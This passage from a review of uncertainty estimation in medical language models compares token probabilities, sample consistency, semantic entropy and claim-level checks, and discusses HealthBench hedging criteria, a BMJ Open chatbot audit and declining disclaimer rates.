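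This calculation assumes that the score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both settings. The results on Chinese questions show that it may not, and no correction learned on English questions would reveal the weaker separation.

Conventional risk models have the same problem. In *Transferring healthcare risk prediction models between Medicaid populations*, a study of the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, a logistic regression trained on one population had an ECE of 0.744 in Virginia. Its best cut-off was 1.000, which suggests that it gave nearly everyone a probability close to 1. This was an extreme case, as two methods designed for such transfers had ECEs of 0.039 and 0.026 before isotonic correction. Isotonic regression substantially improved every model in the study.

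Suitable labelled data for correcting a medical chatbot's token probabilities would be questions from its own users, in their languages, with answers checked by clinicians. Examination questions cost much less to obtain, but a correction fitted to them may not work for users' questions.

### The probability of an answer and the probability of a disease

Before ordering a test, clinicians often want to know the probability that the patient has the disease, called the pre-test probability. One possible estimate is the probability a model assigns to the token "yes" when asked "Does the patient have sepsis?" Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, tested this estimate on 660 hospital patients. Expert physicians had reviewed the charts and found sepsis in 43% of the patients, arrhythmia in 16% and congestive heart failure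 in 11%.

The researchers turned each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results into a paragraph of text. They gave it to two open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat, and asked whether the patient had the disease, with A for yes and B for no. They applied softmax to the logits for A and B to get the probability of disease. In a separate prompt, they asked the models to state this probability as a percentage.

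The mean AUROC was 0.499 for token probability and 0.509 for stated percentages, so neither ranked the patients detectably better than chance. XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, did better on all three diseases. The comparison favoured XGBoost because it was trained on labelled patients from the same group, while the language models were given no examples.

Every token probability fell between 0.323 and 0.337, so the models gave nearly the same probability for every patient. This also explains their calibration errors. A constant prediction of 0.33 would be off by 0.10 for sepsis, 0.17 for arrhythmia and 0.22 for heart failure, close to Mistral's ECEs of 0.07, 0.18 and 0.21. The error for sepsis was low only because the proportion of patients with sepsis happened to be close to 0.33.

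Such a narrow range is odd in two unrelated models, and the researchers' extraction method may have flattened the probabilities. But flattening alone would not have changed how the probabilities ranked the patients, and that ranking was no better than random. Stated percentages had a different fault, in that adding the patient's sex to the prompt changed Llama 3's ECE for heart failure from 0.77 to 0.01.

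Gao and colleagues argue that estimating pre-test probability requires information about disease prevalence and risk in real patients, which language models often lack. The paper's subtitle, "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", also describes a more basic mismatch. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what a text says next, and when a diagnosis is uncertain, the probability of the text can be far from the probability of the disease. If a doctor must write yes or no whenever the chance of pneumonia seems to be 20%, the doctor will write "no" every time, so a model that predicts this doctor's notes perfectly should give "yes" a probability near 0. On examination questions, predicting the text comes close to predicting the truth, because the text that follows usually contains the right answer.

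The researchers also trained XGBoost on the models' internal representations of the patients. For sepsis, this performed almost as well as XGBoost trained on the raw data, with an AUROC of 0.71 for Mistral. The model's representations therefore contained the information needed to rank the patients, though the probability of "yes" didn't reflect it. The model may not have estimated the risk itself, since XGBoost could have learned the relationship from laboratory values preserved in the representations.

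Other comparisons also favor conventional models, with one partial exception. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, conventional models trained on local records outperformed GPT models on data from two hospital sources, even when the prompts included examples of other patients. But in *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, GPT and Gemini came close to XGBoost in predicting who would screen positive for depression, with AUROCs of 0.818 and 0.834 against 0.846. Their Brier scores were worse, at 0.157 and 0.167 against 0.129, and both overestimated the risk. The language models may have done well because questionnaire answers are much closer to ordinary language than a list of blood results is.

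Clinicians' probability estimates are not a safe standard either. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, published in 2023, asked 553 clinicians and GPT-4 for the probability of disease in written cases. For a pneumonia case with a reference range of 25% to 42%, the median estimate was 80% from the clinicians and 72% from GPT-4. After a negative test, the reference range fell to 10% to 19%, and the median estimates were 50% from the clinicians and 25% from GPT-4. GPT-4 stated these estimates as percentages in its answers, so the results don't support using token probabilities to measure confidence. They do suggest that models may not learn accurate pre-test probabilities from text written by clinicians.

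### Where the signal is missing or misleading

Some companies don't let users see token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because the models' interfaces did not provide these probabilities. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers avoids this restriction.

The order of the options can also change the score, because models may favour a particular letter or position regardless of the answer there. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, if one point of A's logit comes from a preference for the letter A, swapping the first two answers gives each a logit of 3. The original answer's probability then falls from 0.83 to 0.46, although the medical question is the same. Asking in several orders and averaging each answer's probabilities reduces the effect but requires more calls.

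Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, asked 1,664 questions, such as which breast had the tumour, about the real records of 183 patients in breast cancer screening or treatment. They listed the answer options alphabetically to avoid positional bias. This keeps question writers from deliberately putting the right answer in a favoured position, but it doesn't remove any bias the model has towards certain positions.

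The probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls with length. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of only 0.12. Because many of their options were longer than one token, Saukkoriipi and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each option and applied softmax to the averages.

Averaging removes the penalty for length but distorts the probabilities. Suppose one option is a single token with a probability of 0.50, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 0.84 each. The model is equally likely to write either, since 0.84⁴ is also about 0.50, but averaging gives the longer option 63% and the shorter one 37%. Averaging can also make a model look too cautious. If the first token of a long wrong option has a probability of 0.01 and the other three have probabilities near 1, the option's probability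 is about 0.01 but its averaged score is about 0.32.

This may contribute to the underconfidence in their results. Llama-3.1-70B was right on 95.7% of the questions, but its confidence averaged 12.3 percentage points lower, and its ECE was also 0.123. Llama-3.3-70B was almost as accurate, at 95.0%, but was slightly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.039. Across the eleven models, ECE ranged from 0.039 to 0.238, and high accuracy did not guarantee good calibration. The researchers left the DeepSeek R1 models out of this test because those models have to write out their reasoning before they answer. By then, the answer's token probability tends to be close to 1, since the text already contains the conclusion.

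Confidence is even harder to measure in free text, because there is no list of options to compare. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models (2025)* notes that the likelihood of a passage depends on its length and on the settings used to generate it. It also depends on wording. A model that assigns a 90% probability to a heart attack might split it equally between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", giving each phrase a probability of 0.45. For long answers, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering (2026)* found that the most reliable calibration came from how often a model reached the same answer when asked repeatedly.

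## Agreement between repeated answers

Language models usually choose each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so a model can answer the same question in different ways. Sample consistency uses how often the answers agree as a confidence score. A diagnosis that a model gives nine times out of ten is probably more likely to be correct than one it gives four times out of ten. The method only requires asking the question repeatedly, so it works with commercial models whose token probabilities are unavailable. It can also be used with free-text answers.

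### From samples to a score

A developer first samples several answers to the same question, often ten, in separate calls. The developer then groups the answers that mean the same thing and converts the group sizes into a number. The simplest choice is the share of answers in the largest group. Another is the entropy,

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where pⱼ is the share of answers in group j. Entropy is 0 when every answer falls into one group, and it rises as the answers spread out. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call this semantic entropy because the groups reflect meaning rather than wording. Their full version weights each answer by its token probabilities. A simpler version only counts answers, and it performed about as well.

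Suppose ten answers split into groups of 7, 2 and 1. With natural logarithms, which give entropy in units called nats,

H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.80

*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of sexual orientation and religion affect medical answers, uses 1 − H / log 4 as a confidence score between 0 and 1 for questions with four options. The table compares the scores for several splits.

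| Split of ten answers | Largest share | Entropy, nats | 1 − H / log 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 9, 1 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| 7, 3 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 5, 5 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 7, 2, 1 | 70% | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| 7, 1, 1, 1 | 70% | 0.94 | 0.32 |

The largest share and the entropy of repeated answers can rank questions differently. A 7-2-1 split is safer than a 5-5 split by largest share but less safe by entropy, which also counts disagreement among the minority answers. Neither score is calibrated by default. If answers with 70% agreement are right 70% of the time, the largest share is calibrated at that level, and an entropy-based confidence of 0.42 for the 7-2-1 split is much too low.

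Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how consistent a model is. A model that chooses an option 90% of the time will choose it in all ten samples about 35% of the time.

Sampling settings can also hide a model's uncertainty. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.6 raises option A's probability from 0.83 to 0.96. Many developers also use nucleus sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a chosen total probability, such as 0.9. At 0.96, option A exceeds that total alone, so the model would choose A every time and the entropy of the sampled answers would be 0.

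### Grouping answers by meaning

Multiple-choice answers are the easiest to group, because the developer can use the option letter. Testoni and Calixto (2025), in *Different Questions, Different Models*, chose this method because grouping with a second model can add errors. But 5% to 6% of their responses did not follow the requested format, so they had a small Llama model match these to an option. It was right in 92 of the 100 cases they checked.

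Free-text answers have no option letters to compare, so Farquhar and colleagues used a second model to compare their meanings. They grouped two answers together only if each implied the other in the context of the question. For a question about the capital of France, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" would be grouped together. This test can be too strict. In one case it separated answers that gave the year of an event from answers that gave the full date, which made the model look uncertain about something it had answered consistently. Anyone adapting the method to medicine would have to decide whether "heart attack" and "inferior heart attack" are the same answer, which depends on whether the location matters for the decision.

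A third method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so a developer can group answers with similar embeddings or measure their average similarity. But similar answers are not always equivalent. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model in Farquhar and colleagues' study sometimes named the protein variant KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes G12D, which is wrong. These two answers could easily have similar embeddings.

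Grouping made a considerable difference when Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of free-form questions, none of them clinical. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping. The gap may be larger for biomedical text. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), which proposes grouping by embedding, tests Gemma-7B on BioASQ, a set of life-science questions. The AUROC was 0.842 with the standard grouping and 0.678 without, by far the largest gap among the five datasets, perhaps partly because biomedical language has many synonyms.

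Entropy can be high even when repeated answers agree, if each answer is a list of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) describes a system that samples several lists, pools their diagnoses, groups them by meaning, and flags the case for review if the entropy is above a threshold. If ten samples all list the same three diagnoses, they agree completely, but each group holds a third of the pooled diagnoses, so the entropy is the highest possible for three groups. The system could therefore flag a case because the model sensibly listed more than one diagnosis.

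### Consistent errors

Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0 whether they are right or wrong. A model that has learned an outdated dose from its training text may repeat it in every sample, in which case resampling will not expose the error. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, as in the sotorasib example, and they state that it does not help with systematic errors.

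Such errors occur on clinical questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that o1, Gemini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 were overconfident, as measured by both agreement and entropy, on problems where their accuracy was low. Smaller models were even more overconfident.

Comparing answers from different models may reveal an error that one model repeats. *CoE* (2026) proposes measuring disagreement between models as well as within each one, because two models can each give the same answer every time and still differ from each other. The comparison helps only if the models make different mistakes, and models trained on much the same medical text may share some.

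### Open-ended questions about diagnosis and treatment

Savage, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model uncertainty proxies*, compared sample consistency with token probability and stated confidence in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. The questions came from the US licensing examination, case reports in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and patient scenarios written for the study. The models answered without a list of options, and physicians marked the answers. To measure sample consistency, the researchers drew 15 answers to each question.

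Sample consistency generally separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or token probability did. The exceptions were Llama 3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did best, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability did best. Stated confidence was consistently too high.

Consistency mostly separated correct from incorrect answers better on diagnosis questions than on treatment questions. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, the best consistency measure had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 on diagnosis and 0.56 to 0.71 on treatment. Llama 3 was the exception, with 0.68 on diagnosis and 0.75 on treatment. Savage and colleagues suggest that treatment questions often have several partly correct answers but only one "best" choice. A model can then repeatedly give a reasonable treatment that the answer key marks as wrong.

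The researchers measured agreement in two ways, by comparing the answers' embeddings and by having GPT-4 count the matching answers. Embeddings gave slightly higher AUROCs on diagnosis (0.68 to 0.79, compared with 0.66 to 0.74 for GPT-4's counts). However, nearly all the embedding scores fell between 0.8 and 1.0, even though the models were often wrong. A hospital would need cases with known answers to convert those scores into usable percentages. GPT-4's counts were better calibrated without any correction.

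### Ten open models across eleven specialties

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) ran a larger test with newer models. It asked ten open models 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven specialties and sorted the questions into six types, such as diagnosis, treatment and definition. To compute semantic entropy, it sampled ten answers per question, shuffling the options each time, and grouped the answers by the option chosen.

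Semantic entropy performed best overall of the three methods. The other two use the token probabilities of a single answer, one by averaging them and the other by adding up their negative logarithms. The table shows results for the two reasoning models on the six more common specialties.

| Method | DeepSeek-R1-70B, AUROC | DeepSeek-R1-70B, ECE | s1.1-32B, AUROC | s1.1-32B, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
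| Average token probability | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.735 | 0.159 |
| Summed negative log-probability | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.773 | 0.128 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.837 | 0.051 | 0.861 | 0.065 |

Both token-probability methods cover the whole final answer, including its explanation. In Bentegeac and colleagues' study, the probability of the option letter alone did better than whole-reply perplexity, but Testoni and Calixto did not test it. Their prompt told the models to begin with the letter. If a model does so without reasoning first, the share of samples choosing an option mostly estimates that letter's probability, averaged over ten option orders.

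The probability of the answer letter could therefore give much of the same result in one call. For Llama 3.1-70b, Bentegeac and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.84 from the letter's probability alone, and Testoni and Calixto measured 0.87 from semantic entropy at a temperature of 1. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 0.73 and 0.81. The two studies used different questions, so these comparisons are rough. Sampling has a clearer advantage when a model reasons before answering, because the letter's probability is then usually close to 1.

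The comparison with stated confidence is less certain. *Mind the Gap* ranks stated confidence below semantic entropy in its main text, but according to an appendix, the researchers left this method out. The appendix may be left over from the 2025 version, which did not test stated confidence.

Across all ten models at a temperature of 1, semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.67 for Mistral-7B to 0.90 for DeepSeek-R1-70B. ECEs ranged from 0.030 to 0.119, and DeepSeek-R1-70B had the worst. Its accuracy and calibration were better at the study's usual temperature of 0.6, so a hospital that changes the temperature should check the calibration again.

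#### Variation by specialty and question type

The most accurate model was often not the one with the best confidence scores. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1-70B got about 89% of the questions right and Llama-3.1-70B about 85%, but the Llama model was better calibrated. Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model, had the highest AUROC overall and on every question type, despite low accuracy and poor calibration. In obstetrics and gynaecology it answered only about half the questions correctly, but its confidence scores were still the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones. This may be because a small model often guesses, and its guesses vary from sample to sample, whereas more of a large model's errors are the same in every sample.

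Definition questions were the easiest, and questions about procedures and operations were the hardest. Confidence scores were generally worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on the harder types. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, a model with extra biomedical training, had the highest accuracy on procedure questions (71.5%) but the worst calibration and discrimination on them.

Some of the variation between specialties is probably due to chance. Testoni and Calixto tested GPT-4.1 separately and found an AUROC of 0.90 in cardiology and 0.75 in gastroenterology. Each figure depends on only about 15 wrong answers, so much of the gap could be due to chance.

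In speech-language pathology, every model scored between 27% and 35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4.1's AUROC was 0.50. Oddly, GPT-4.1 did no better there than much smaller models, although it scored about 90% in most other specialties. Faulty questions or answer keys could produce this pattern, but Testoni and Calixto did not test for them.

Their calibration figures for GPT-4.1 also need checking. In speech-language pathology, the average of its ECE and Brier score is 0.016. A Brier score low enough to give that average would require high confidence on nearly all the right answers and low confidence on nearly all the wrong ones, and the AUROC would then be far above 0.50. So these figures can't support the claim that GPT-4.1 is well calibrated.

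### Combining agreement with stated confidence

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on 94 quiz cases from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. Each case had images, brief clinical details and a list of possible answers. The models answered each case 20 times and stated their confidence each time.

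The researchers also devised a hybrid score. For each option, they multiplied the share of samples that chose it by the average confidence stated in those samples, and they used the highest result. If 14 of 20 samples choose an option with an average confidence of 90%, its score is 0.7 × 0.9, or 63%. The table shows accuracy by majority vote and the AUROC of each confidence score.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence, first answer | Largest share | Entropy score | Hybrid |
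|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement was far better than stated confidence for Gemini 3 Pro and slightly better for GPT-5. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, a single stated confidence did at least as well as agreement across 20 samples. GPT-4o showed consistent error, since its answers were almost as repeatable as Gemini 3 Pro's but fewer than half were right.

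Han and colleagues consider the hybrid score the most reliable of the measures. Its AUROC was only 0.01 to 0.05 higher than that of the largest share, while the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.1 on either side. They acknowledge that they developed the score on the same 94 cases, so it needs testing on new ones.

The hybrid score had a lower ECE than the largest share in all four models, for example 0.098 against 0.206 in GPT-5. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the models were overconfident and multiplying a share by a stated confidence can only lower it or leave it unchanged. The same multiplication would make an underconfident model's calibration worse.

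### The cost of ten answers

For one ultrasound case, a single GPT-5 answer took an average of 71 seconds and used about 6,300 tokens. Ten answers took 948 seconds, almost 16 minutes, and used about 64,000 tokens. GPT-4o took 6 seconds for one answer and 59 for ten. The times for ten answers are the sums of the separate calls, so a hospital that sent all ten at once would wait less but pay for the same number of tokens. It would still wait for the slowest call, and a few calls to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took more than 500 seconds.

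Han and colleagues concluded that about ten answers per case were enough, but fewer may not be. For Gemini 3 Pro, the correlation between correctness and the share of answers matching the most common one was 0.35 with five answers and about 0.5 with 15. Majority voting can also improve accuracy, but only Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved significantly, from 49% to 55%.

Whether sampling repeated answers is worth the extra computation depends on the alternatives. On short multiple-choice questions, the option letter's token probability may be nearly as good and requires only one answer. If a model's token probabilities are unavailable, or if it reasons at length or answers in free text, a developer has fewer good alternatives to sampling. For reasoning models, Testoni and Calixto also tested a score based on features of the written reasoning, which performed nearly as well as semantic entropy and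 required only one answer.

Han and colleagues also mention adaptive sampling, which varies the number of answers from question to question. A system could, for example, sample three answers and continue only if they differ. This would save most of the computation on easy questions, but it would miss some doubtful answers. If a model chooses an option 70% of the time, its first three answers will all be that option about a third of the time.

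## Uncertainty in free-text medical advice

Most of the scores described so far apply to a single answer, such as an option letter or a diagnosis. A reply to a patient usually makes many claims, and some can be right while others are wrong. Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot which painkiller he can use for his back. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen may raise his risk of bleeding, although this varies from person to person, and that he can take up to 6 grams of paracetamol a day instead. The reply hedges the bleeding risk, which is well established, but gives no caveat for the paracetamol dose, which is dangerous because the usual adult maximum is 4 grams a day.

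If the whole reply had a single confidence score of 70%, the man would not know which part to doubt. He also would not know whether the score meant the chance that every claim is right, the average chance across the claims, or the chance that the main recommendation is right. These can differ widely. If a reply makes ten independent claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%.

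### Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim-level methods score each claim in a reply separately. A developer first splits the reply into short true-or-false statements, usually with the help of a language model. The developer can then sample more replies to the same question and count how many support each statement. If eight of ten further replies give 4 grams as the limit and two give 6, the 6-gram claim scores 20%. The developer has to decide how to count any replies that don't mention a limit. Alternatively, the developer can turn each statement into a question, ask the model that question separately, and check whether its answer matches the statement.

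Wu, Yu and Zhou (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation of Large Language Models in Medical Question Answering*, tested an early method of the question-asking kind, which they call two-phase verification:

1. The model answers the medical question and explains its answer step by step.
2. For each statement in the explanation, the model writes a question that tests it.
3. The model answers each of these questions without seeing the explanation.
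4. The model answers each question again, this time with the statement in front of it.
5. A smaller language model judges whether the two answers imply each other. If they don't, the statement counts as inconsistent.

The uncertainty of the original answer is then

U = inconsistent statements / all statements in the explanation

One of their examples is the statement that ringed sideroblasts, which are abnormal precursors of red blood cells, are characteristic of iron overload. The test question is which condition these cells typically indicate. If the model answers "sideroblastic anaemia" at step 3 and "iron overload" at step 4, the statement is inconsistent. If it is the only inconsistent statement out of five, U is 0.2.

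An earlier method, chain-of-verification, skips step 4 and asks the model whether its independent answer agrees with the statement. Wu and colleagues added the step because two answers to the same question are easier to compare than an answer and a statement, which often differ in wording or detail even when they agree on the facts.

They tested two Llama 2 chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on multiple-choice and yes/no/maybe questions. The table shows AUROCs.

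| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Chain-of-verification | Two-phase verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, PubMedQA | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 7B, MedQA | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 7B, MedMCQA | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 13B, PubMedQA | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 13B, MedQA | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| 13B, MedMCQA | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Two-phase verification had the best average, 0.59, which is not far above chance. Weak models may be partly responsible. The 7B model got only 30% of the MedQA questions right. If it either knew an answer or guessed blindly among four options, more than three-quarters of its right answers were lucky guesses. A lucky guess can come with a false explanation, and a method that correctly flags the explanation is then penalised because the chosen option was right. The comparison with semantic entropy is less favourable to two-phase verification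 than it looks, because Wu and colleagues sampled only five answers at a low temperature. Semantic entropy did better in Testoni and Calixto's later tests, which used ten samples from newer models.

A more basic limitation is that the study scored only the final answers. It did not check whether the flagged statements were false, so it doesn't show that the method could identify which sentences a patient should doubt. Like resampling, the method misses errors that the model makes consistently. Wu and colleagues tried adding passages from Wikipedia, but these were often irrelevant to the question.

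*Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to estimate the uncertainty of each token in an existing clinical summary without new samples. The method runs the summary through a language model and uses the model's internal signals. The two most consistent predictors were the surrounding text and how much the patient's record changed the model's score for a token. If a summary mentions a penicillin allergy and the record doesn't make those words more likely, the record may not support them. The method can therefore point to particular words, but it has to learn from labelled examples. It also looks for claims that the record doesn't support, so it would probably miss an error copied from the record.

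Summaries can also lose the hedges that a doctor wrote. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) tested three models on 1,200 clinical documents containing 9,184 statements, each labelled with one of five levels of certainty. When the models summarised or revised the text, they kept the original level less than half the time. About two in five of the statements that remained became definite, the kind of change that turns "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". A more guarded prompt helped only slightly. Confident wording in a summary is therefore poor evidence that the doctor was confident.

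### Grading hedges with physicians' criteria

A hedge in prose has no percentage to compare with accuracy, so researchers usually grade it against written criteria. The best-known set belongs to HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares a Chinese benchmark with HealthBench, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the answer's net points divided by the maximum possible.

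One of HealthBench's seven themes is responding under uncertainty, which tests whether the model hedges when symptoms are ambiguous or evidence is weak. Asking for missing information is a separate theme. The documentation for another implementation, Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, lists 1,071 conversations on uncertainty, about a fifth of the total. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user demands a definitive cause for a headache and refuses to provide more information. An answer earns 5 points for appropriate hedging and another 5 for addressing the question and recommending professional advice.

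Physicians also labelled many of the conversations by type of uncertainty. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.4% where only the medicine was unsettled and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer a question that medicine hasn't settled. Scores for hedging are least reliable when context is missing or the wording is ambiguous, because physicians disagree more about those conversations.

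The criteria assess whether an answer hedges appropriately in one conversation. They don't measure calibration, because nobody checks whether claims the model calls "likely" are right more often than claims it calls "possible". An automated grader may also miss the difference between such terms. In *Possible or Definite?*, Gemini 2.5 Flash handled clear-cut categories well but had difficulty distinguishing "probable" from "possible".

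The scoring can also reward extra caveats. OpenAI now adjusts HealthBench scores for length, deducting 2.99 points out of 100 for every 500 characters above 2,000. Adding a 150-character caveat to an answer already above 2,000 characters therefore lowers the score by about 0.9 points. But if the caveat meets a 5-point criterion in a conversation with 50 points available, it adds 10 points to the score, unless another criterion penalises needless hedging.

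OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026, corrected 22 September) gives the latest official HealthBench results. After the length adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on the full benchmark, against 57.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 56.5 for GPT-5.5. On the 1,000 hardest conversations it scored 36.6, against 33.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models compared scored between 95.1 and 95.6 on the criteria physicians had agreed on. OpenAI believes frontier models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on HealthBench, where further gains would mean little.

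The system card does not score responding under uncertainty separately, so readers can infer little about hedging from these totals. *Health-SCORE* (2026), citing the original HealthBench results, reports that frontier models did worst on health data tasks, such as interpreting laboratory results. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI states that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at explaining uncertainty, but gives no figure.

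Scores from different sources are hard to compare. Inspect Evals tested the model o1 on 250 of the conversations with agreed criteria, using GPT-4o mini as the grader, and found an error rate of 20%, compared with the original figure of 8%. That difference is far larger than the gaps between OpenAI's recent models, and the cheaper grader or the smaller sample could explain it.

### The BMJ Open audit

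In April 2026, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues published an audit of chatbots' health advice in BMJ Open. They put 50 questions to each of five publicly available chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), and two experts rated the 250 answers. The experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, with 30% somewhat and 19.6% highly so (HealthDay, *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics*, 2026).

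According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers chose subjects prone to misinformation, including stem cells and athletic performance, and wrote prompts to "strain" the models towards bad answers. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often chatbots give bad advice in ordinary use, and the researchers acknowledge that their method may have overstated the problem. They collected the answers in February 2025, so the chatbot versions they tested were at least 14 months old when the audit appeared.

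The release describes 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) as highly problematic. That figure probably includes all of Grok's problematic answers, since ScienceAlert gives the same percentage as Grok's total. ScienceAlert's totals for ChatGPT and Meta AI are 52% and 50%.

The raters judged accuracy, completeness and whether an answer gave unscientific claims the same standing as scientific ones. BMJ Group reports that the answers were consistently confident, with few caveats, but the audit did not measure calibration or test whether the more confident answers were more often right.

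The chatbots refused only two of the 250 questions. Meta AI gave both refusals, in response to questions about anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments. The refusals may reflect its developer's content rules rather than doubt about the answer. Refusing so few questions is not necessarily a fault here, since the questions had evidence-based answers and a good reply would have corrected the misconception.

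The audit suggests that tests with fixed answers can understate the risks of free-text answers. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers. However, these questions typically asked for a list, which gives a chatbot more chances to include something harmful.

### Hedges and routine disclaimers

A useful hedge shows which claim is doubtful and preferably why. "This rash is probably eczema, but ringworm can look the same until a doctor tests a skin scraping" does both. "I am an AI, not a doctor" applies equally to right and wrong answers, so a chatbot that adds it to every answer doesn't help the reader find the errors, just as Model A's constant 80% didn't.

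Advice to see a doctor can also accompany an unjustified diagnosis. In *PediatricAnxietyBench* (2025), a test of two Llama models on questions from worried parents, 288 of 300 answers referred the parent to a professional and 37 gave an inappropriate definite diagnosis. At least 25 answers must have done both. (The exact rates are uncertain, because the researchers collected 600 answers but calculated these percentages from 300.)

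*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often 17 models gave disclaimers when asked 500 common patient questions, three times each. It counted only explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional or can't replace one, not advice to consult a doctor. The average disclaimer rate fell from 26.3% for models from 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

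These averages make the decline look steadier than it was. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. In 2024, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, while the other eight models from that year averaged just over 1%, if all nine are weighted equally. Still, rates also fell within OpenAI, whose GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimers, and within Google, whose Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1% of answers.

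Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall in disclaimers for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure looks wrong, because Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images, and averaging these with the other three models' rates gives about 10%.

A broader definition that counts referrals as well as disclaimers gives very different results. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, published in 2026, applied this definition to 908 answers from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that fewer than 1% had neither. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers under the strict definition, made an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers. The models referred patients more firmly when the case was more urgent, so referrals carried some information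 about the patient's condition, which is different from information about whether the answer was right.

Different definitions of a disclaimer don't fully explain why reported rates vary. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of children's hip radiographs, used a definition close to the strict one and found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers. Sharma and colleagues found rates near zero for late-2024 versions of GPT-4o on other images. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, models including ChatGPT 5 gave disclaimers in 82.8% of text answers about low back pain but only 28% of answers about images. Differences in prompts, model versions or how the researchers accessed the models may explain this variation, so no single rate describes current chatbots.

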